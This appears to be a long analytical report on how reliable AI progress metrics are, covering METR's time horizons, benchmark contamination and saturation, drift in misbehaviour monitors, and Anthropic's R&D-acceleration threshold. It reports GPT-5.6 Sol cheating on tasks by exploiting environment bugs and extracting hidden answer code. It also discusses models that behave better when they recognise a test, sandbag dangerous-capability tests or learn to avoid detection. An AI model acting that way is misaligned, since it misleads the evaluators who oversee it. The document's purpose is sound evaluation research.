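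The audit leaves a wide range for the model's pass rate on sound tasks, from 70% to 100%. If it passed all 249 broken tasks, it passed 338 of the 482 sound ones, and if it passed only 105 broken tasks, it passed every sound one. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 37% to 89%.

These ranges overlap, so the two total scores don't prove that Mythos 5 is better on sound tasks. But GPT-5.5 could match it on those tasks only if Mythos 5 had passed about 159 more of the broken tasks than GPT-5.5 did. That would be a very large difference, and publishing per-task results would show whether it exists.

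### Deciding without the score

A common reply to the sceptics is that a company has to decide whether to release an agent, regardless of what it thinks of the benchmarks. Without a score, the decision would rest on demonstrations and the impressions of people who have tried the agent, which nobody has validated either.

Impressions can be wrong. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down open-source developers, which surprised METR and other experts. But this example also counts against the scores, because the experts' impressions came partly from a flawed one. According to METR, the result was surprising partly because the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

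In theory, extra information can't make decisions worse on average for someone who knows how reliable it is, because they can always ignore it. With an unvalidated score, the reliability is unknown. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is ready for release, and would release it if the chance were at least 70%. The agent reaches a score that the developer believes ready agents are four times as likely to reach as unready ones, so the developer raises its estimate to 80% and releases the agent. But if memorised answers let unready agents reach that score just as often as ready ones, the chance is still 50%, and without the score the developer would have made the better decision not to release.

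The reply therefore holds when the developer can put limits on the error and would make the same choice anywhere within them. For instance, suppose a company needs an agent that can pass more than half of the sound tasks in SWE-bench Pro. It could choose Mythos 5, since the lowest estimate is 70%, provided the model didn't copy or remember many of its answers. A company that needs 90% couldn't rely on the score. The reply also holds for choices that are easy to reverse, such as which of several agents to try first.

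The case for relying on an unvalidated score is much weaker when the developer could get better evidence in time. METR's study needed only four maintainers, and a company about to release a coding agent could afford a similar review. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests that resemble university entrance exams, with secret questions, the same supervised conditions for every model, and regular replacement of old questions. These tests would supplement open benchmarks.

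Caban's position is compatible with much of this, since he accepts that current scores give some indication of direction. The hardest case is a possible danger for which no validated test exists yet. The cost rule can then justify a precaution that takes little time or money after a worrying score on an unvalidated test. A reassuring score from the same test is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, because the developer doesn't know how often a dangerous model would get one.

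## Whether a metric's error stays the same over time

A constant error cancels when a developer compares two readings, but a drifting error can reverse the result. When misbehaviour halved from 2% to 1% in the earlier example, the monitor's flag rate fell from 3.56% to 2.78%. Suppose that the monitor's false positive rate also rises from 2% to 3%, perhaps because the agents have started to do unfamiliar but harmless work. The second flag rate is then:

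0.80 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 3.77%

The developer sees more flags, even though the agents misbehave half as often. A rise in the false positive rate to 2.8% would be enough to hide the whole improvement, because nearly all transcripts are harmless and a small increase in the rate adds many flags.

Drift in sensitivity can cause the opposite mistake. If the agents write down less of their reasoning and sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, the flag rate drops to 2.76% even though misbehaviour stays at 2%. The flag rate would have been almost the same if misbehaviour had halved and sensitivity had stayed at 80%.

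The developer can look for drift by running the monitor every quarter on the same archive of labelled transcripts. This detects changes in the monitor, such as an update to the model behind it, but not changes in the agents. To detect changes in the agents, people have to label new transcripts each quarter. About 2,000 harmless transcripts per quarter are enough to tell a false positive rate of 3% from one of 2%.

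How much a metric's error can drift before a trend becomes unreliable depends on how much the true value has changed. METR's time horizon is a good case to study because METR has published several versions of it and many checks of it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a metric that expresses how difficult tasks are by how long they take humans. It does not measure how long the model works.

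METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

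Each model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. METR (2026), in an analysis from March, gives the equation:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its index. Each model has its own fitted h and β. The time horizon h is the task length at which the probability of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks.

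METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For the same model it is only 24 minutes.

### Three doubling times from one table

METR summarises progress by how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. In January 2026, it replaced its set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 and published doubling times for both (METR, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
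|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Anyone who quotes a growth rate from this table therefore has to say which period it covers. The shorter periods may show faster growth because progress really sped up. But they also contain fewer models and give more weight to recent ones, which METR can measure least precisely.

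The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2024, the horizon has grown about 10-fold a year on the old tasks and 17-fold on the new ones. METR ran 14 models on the new set, which amounts to a link study. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for the earlier models and rose for the later ones. METR had also switched to different testing software, but it found that this explained relatively little of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

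The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. A long trend is also less sensitive to this kind of error. Suppose METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, so that the latest horizons are twice as long as they should be. That adds one false doubling. A doubling time of 196 days gives 13 doublings in seven years, and removing one raises the doubling time to about 213 days. A doubling time of 89 days gives only about four doublings in one year, and removing one raises it to about 118 days.

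This error is plausible, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. One of the original paper's main authors accepts, in a January 2026 note for METR, that a systematic mistake in these task lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Such an error doesn't affect the growth rate if it scales every task's time by the same factor. It would if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look too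 short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

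The best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024. Some of the fast growth since 2023 may therefore come from the scale. The flat stretch can't explain the growth after o1, however. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, which means one doubling every 3.4 months over those 14 months, close to METR's fastest figure.

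### Why the newest values are the least certain

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months if the true value were 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it were 66 hours.

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. No task in its set takes a person more than about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR had little data on where the model's success rate drops. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

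Where data are sparse, the result depends more on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fit, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve too shallow. Most of a strong model's results are on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those points reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the model's estimated horizon was too long. Weak models' estimated horizons tended to be too short. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

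The mistake had therefore made growth look slightly too fast. Cutting the last value by 20% removes only a third of a doubling. If the horizon had doubled every 89 days for two years, the doubling time from the first value to the corrected last one would be about 92 days.

METR also tried other curves and found that reasonable choices could change the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. This happened because the standard curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing very easy tasks. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

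Errors in the human times also matter more for the newest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Many of the tasks that appear longest probably do so because someone happened to be slow or an expert guessed too high. This bias had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but METR's rough calculations suggest that correcting for it would reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%. METR is very unsure of the size of this effect. Because the bias began to matter only when models reached the longest tasks, it adds to the apparent growth in horizons.

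### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

The problem became much worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as trying to get a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

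| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Even at the fastest growth rate in METR's January table, the best models would need more than a year to improve that much.

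METR considers none of these values a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do and produces a value far beyond the range the tasks can measure. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

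The standard rule can underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, even though the rule looks more cautious. It can also overestimate a model if METR fails to notice its cheating. Applying the same rule to every model doesn't keep the error constant if some models cheat much more than others. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

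METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but because the conclusion relied on the trend, the value for GPT-5.6 Sol is not independent evidence that the trend continued.

### The November 2026 update

METR returned to the problem on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that growth was still exponential for some capabilities.

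Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit the earlier ones. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 46 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the February estimate is very uncertain and the tasks have changed.

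### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. On an ordinary benchmark, saturation makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose a model's score follows the S-shaped curve and its capability rises by one unit a year. Starting from 50%, its score rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though capability rises steadily.

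Faulty questions can lower the highest score a model can reach honestly. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which OpenAI's models scored 86.4% in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. The small gains are therefore weak evidence of how fast the models' knowledge improved.

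Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks of language models. For each one, they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divided it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is:

S = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they consider high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated.

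The count of 29 depends heavily on how the noise is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 93% and 90%. Their method gives a standard error of 8.8 points and an index of 0.89, while the usual formula gives 2 points and 0.10. When they tried the usual formula on their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

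The index also measures only how close the top scores are, and they can be close at a low level because current models share a weakness. To tell whether saturation has flattened a trend, an evaluator should also look at the tasks that the best models still fail. If most of those tasks are faulty, the benchmark has little room left to show improvement, but if they are sound and hard, progress may really have slowed.

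METR's horizon behaves differently near the limit because it has no maximum value. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated. This widened the interval and, if METR's analysis of human times is right, biased the newest values upward. That bias would make progress look faster on METR's chart, whereas saturation makes it look slower on MMLU.

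### Test questions in the training data

OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified questions had leaked into training data. This kind of contamination usually makes a trend in scores too steep, because later models have had more chances to see the questions.

Suppose that a model can truly solve a share s of a benchmark's questions, and that a share q has leaked and the model answers all of those correctly. If the leaked questions are no easier than the others, its score is:

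s + q(1 − s)

A model that can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions scores 64% if a tenth of the questions have leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. If three tenths have leaked, it scores 72%. If the leak grows this much between two generations of models, the benchmark shows a gain of 8 points even if the models are equally capable. If the leak shrinks, for example because a developer starts removing test questions from its training data, the benchmark understates progress.

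One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on public and secret questions. About 15% of the tasks in METR's January set are public. When METR left them out, the horizon of most models changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR thinks this drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, and it found reasons to doubt that contamination was the cause. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public tasks in which a model has to optimise a program or the training of another model, and Opus 4.6 is generally very good at such tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A gap between public and secret tasks is a reason to investigate, but it can also arise because the two groups test different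 skills.

An evaluator can test for contamination more cleanly by writing new questions after a model's training has ended, matching them to the old ones in subject and difficulty, and checking whether the model does worse on them. Ulurmak and Kurban mention LiveBench, a benchmark that draws its questions from recent sources to limit contamination. The evaluator still needs a link study with some older models, because otherwise a drop in score caused by harder questions could be mistaken for the effect of removing contamination.

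A benchmark may not stay useful for long even if its questions are kept secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. But their sample included only four private benchmarks, and saturation is not the same as contamination, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions secret.

### Models that recognise a test

Newer models may also be better at detecting that they are being tested. If they behave better when they detect a test, a safety benchmark will show an improvement that doesn't carry over to real use.

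Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20% of the cases it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of the test cases, the measured misbehaviour rate is 18%. If its successor recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 8%, even though both models misbehave equally often in real use. In peralice's small experiment, two generations of a Claude model showed a similar pattern.

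Evaluation awareness can make scores too low or too high. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study looked worse in the test than in real use, apparently because they often misunderstood the test's purpose. On a test of dangerous abilities, a model that recognises the situation might deliberately do badly, which would make its abilities appear to grow more slowly. It might instead look for weaknesses in the scoring and get a higher score than it deserves. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding the same amount to every result.

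Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal some cases in which it recognises a test. For example, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. But this method misses models that recognise a test without saying so in their reasoning, and the number of missed cases may grow as models change. A more direct method is to test each generation with and without a cue that it is being tested, then compare the cue's effect across generations. If the effect grows, the trend from the standard test is suspect. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

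METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in observed misbehaviour is good news only if there is separate evidence that evaluators would still notice misbehaviour if it occurred.

### Which claims about a trend survive

We can be very confident that time horizons have risen on the kind of task METR covers. The horizon rose roughly 200-fold, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The metric's error would have to change by a factor of 200 to explain the whole increase, and the errors that METR and its critics have found are mostly factors of 2 or 3. Even at 5 hours, the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, the increase is 86-fold.

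The rough growth rate also holds up. The horizon has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period and the tasks. METR's January note defends the long-run slope while acknowledging complete uncertainty about whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

How much progress has accelerated is less certain. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days after o1, it would have reached about 3 hours by February 2026. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, so the interval alone doesn't explain the difference, but its width combined with a twofold overestimate of the longest tasks could. Some acceleration is still likely, because Epoch AI found it in most of the metrics it checked and the reported doubling time in November was again short. But these data can't distinguish a doubling time of 89 days from one of 131 days.

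Claims about individual models are even weaker. According to the January note, it is pointless to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. Predicted dates also depend heavily on the assumed trend. On the original paper's long-run trend, models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. With a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach it in spring 2027.

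A trend on METR's tasks also doesn't establish the same trend in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models complete much shorter tasks in real research, and that their progress there is much slower than METR's trend suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for checking part of this argument. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

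Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below a working week, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a crude calculation from four numbers, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. It suggests that Naam is right about the level and about reliable performance, but that growth at 50% success is similar on both sets of tasks.

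## Whether a growth estimate can settle that a threshold was crossed

A rough growth rate is often enough for following progress. But Anthropic has a safety rule that depends on a growth rate, so it has to decide how to apply the rule when the estimate is uncertain. The rule concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, and one way to reach its threshold is for Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast. METR's estimate of the acceleration in November 2026 was 1.9.

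### What the threshold requires

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers the company watches for and how it plans to respond. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to reach it. Anthropic would reach it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of improvement doubled, so that Anthropic made "as much progress in one year" as the baseline rate would produce in two.

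Several conditions apply to the doubling:

- Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the cause isn't simply more staff or computing power.
- Even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.
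- Anthropic may either "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

According to the policy, doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose the pace is proportional to √(LC), where L is the amount of research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubles the effective labour and C stays the same, the pace rises by only 41%. Doubling the pace would take four times as much labour.

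Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an earlier version of the policy said the company would stop past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3, from February 2026, replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic now plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review.

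Some of this work is under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, on 6 October. The system was meant to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme could. But thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and Anthropic can change its plans at any time.

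### Estimates before November

Anthropic's early evidence came partly from a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's size and wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

The benchmark evidence depended heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line with a bend to its models' scores and compared the slopes before and after the bend. Growth after the bend was 1.86 times as fast as before it when the bend was at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast when it was at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was close to the trend from before the bend. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one apparent sign of acceleration was a single data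 point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

One good model raises a fitted slope even if the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and one model lands 6 points above the trend line. If later models stay 6 points above the old trend line, progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Only a gap that keeps growing shows a lasting acceleration.

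Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated from this that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Even if he is right, output per researcher could double without the pace of progress doubling, as in the √(LC) example.

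Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later read a private version of the report and calculated from its figures that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "by less than a factor of 2", was therefore accurate, but readers would hardly guess from it that the figure was so close to 2. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

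In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. In its filings for a stock market listing, Anthropic continued to say that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold until 10 November, when it removed that statement.

### What METR found

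METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers, and records of how much the company spent running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted material.

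The estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version also includes internal benchmarks and scores for unreleased models. If b₁ is the index's yearly growth before October 2025 and b₂ its growth since then, the acceleration is:

g = b₂/b₁

The index's arbitrary unit cancels in this ratio, as it does with Epoch's index, but an error in the earlier growth rate doesn't. If the true earlier rate were 20% higher than the measured one, the acceleration would be 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6.

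The 95% confidence interval for the growth ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Fitting a skewed curve to that interval gives a rough probability of 40 to 55% that the ratio is above 2, so a doubling is about as likely as not.

Unreleased models strengthen the case that the trend has changed. According to The Indian Express, METR had data on three models that finished training between July and October. The newer internal models continued the steeper trend, while the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in the Haiku card, to 1.9.

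METR thinks that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement, and it is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for doubts about the index.

Much of the doubt concerns the tasks, because the index covers work that a program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Progress may be slower on messy tasks, such as choosing a research question. METR also says progress during the baseline period, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR's estimate could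 also turn out too low if AI automates more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The slope of a capabilities index includes acceleration from every cause, whereas Anthropic's threshold is partly about the cause. If s is the share of the extra growth that came from AI, the acceleration attributable to AI is:

a = 1 + s(g − 1)

An overall acceleration of 1.9 means extra growth of 0.9. If 60% of that came from AI, the acceleration attributable to AI is 1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 1.5. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra growth, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

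| Share of extra growth due to AI | If overall acceleration is 1.5 | If it is 1.9 | If it is 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 60% | 1.30 | 1.54 | 2.08 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.80 |

So someone could accept METR's best estimates and still agree with Anthropic that AI had not doubled the pace of progress by itself. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier level before AI alone accounted for a doubling.

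However, the policy's wording seems less strict. It requires a doubling overall, but only a plausible case that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. On this reading, a 60% share would probably satisfy the second condition, and METR's estimate would be only 0.1 below the threshold.

METR reached its view of the cause partly by ruling out others, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR ruled out these causes.

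A new training method can also raise the slope for a long time without AI doing much of the research. For example, Epoch AI linked the earlier acceleration in its index to reasoning models. METR also thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025. Finding that growth has doubled is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that AI did the research.

Interviews and surveys provide more direct evidence of AI's role, but they are hard to interpret. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In the √(LC) example, 12 times as much labour would multiply the pace of progress by about 3.5, well above METR's central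 estimate. Either the staff overestimated their gains or something other than labour limited progress more than the example assumes.

Even with perfect data, the share of a speedup caused by AI may have no single value. Suppose that a better training method alone would multiply the pace by 1.3, AI assistance alone would multiply it by 1.46, and the two together would multiply it by 1.9, an increase of 0.9 times the original pace. Removing AI would eliminate 0.6 of that 0.9, which suggests a share of 67%. But adding AI to the old method would have increased the pace by 0.46 times the original, which suggests a share of 51%. Evaluators could defend either figure, so anyone who sets a threshold based on the share has to specify which comparison to use.

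### Has Anthropic crossed the line?

After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have "already been crossed". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that they hadn't. The two judgements are compatible because the review concerns July and Cotra was writing in November.

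Critics say the public evidence is too thin to establish much. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Others question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it free access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw one because they were looking for it.

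Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day METR published its report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their own research. He also promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy.

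Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card describes one model and the filing describes where Anthropic expects its research to go.

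METR's growth estimate therefore didn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed. It made a doubling plausible, but Anthropic's decision was based partly on forecasts that outsiders can't see. The filing doesn't specify which future models the company considered, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of the redactions.

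Relying on forecasts is reasonable because benchmark trends reveal acceleration late. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and new models usually land within 3 points of the trend. If progress doubles in speed, new models will take about two and a half months to reach 3 points above the old trend, and it will take several more models to show that the change is lasting. The research behind each model also happens before anyone can test it. Anthropic acknowledged in an early November filing that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

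### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published another measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates AI's role in the company's AI research and development from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

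Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate work by models in its own family, or treat a confident account of a task as proof that the AI led it. If the rating model treated the same kind of work the same way in both months, these errors couldn't explain most of the rise, because wrongly rating more than about 1% of the work as AL4 would have put the February figure above 1%.

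But the work itself probably changed. In February, most tasks may have been far below AL4 and easy to rate. By August, many may have been close to the line. Suppose that Claude truly led 10% of the work in August, that 60% of the rest was borderline, and that the rater put 30% of the borderline work too high. The index would then show:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 26%

In this example, Claude's role has grown at least tenfold since February, but the August figure is more than twice the true one. The index therefore supports the claim that Claude's role is growing much more clearly than the claim that Claude leads a quarter of the research. People could check that share by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

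The index is even weaker evidence on whether the pace of progress has doubled. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the tasks Claude leads are not the ones that hold up research. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, so a count of what Claude leads misses much of the effect.

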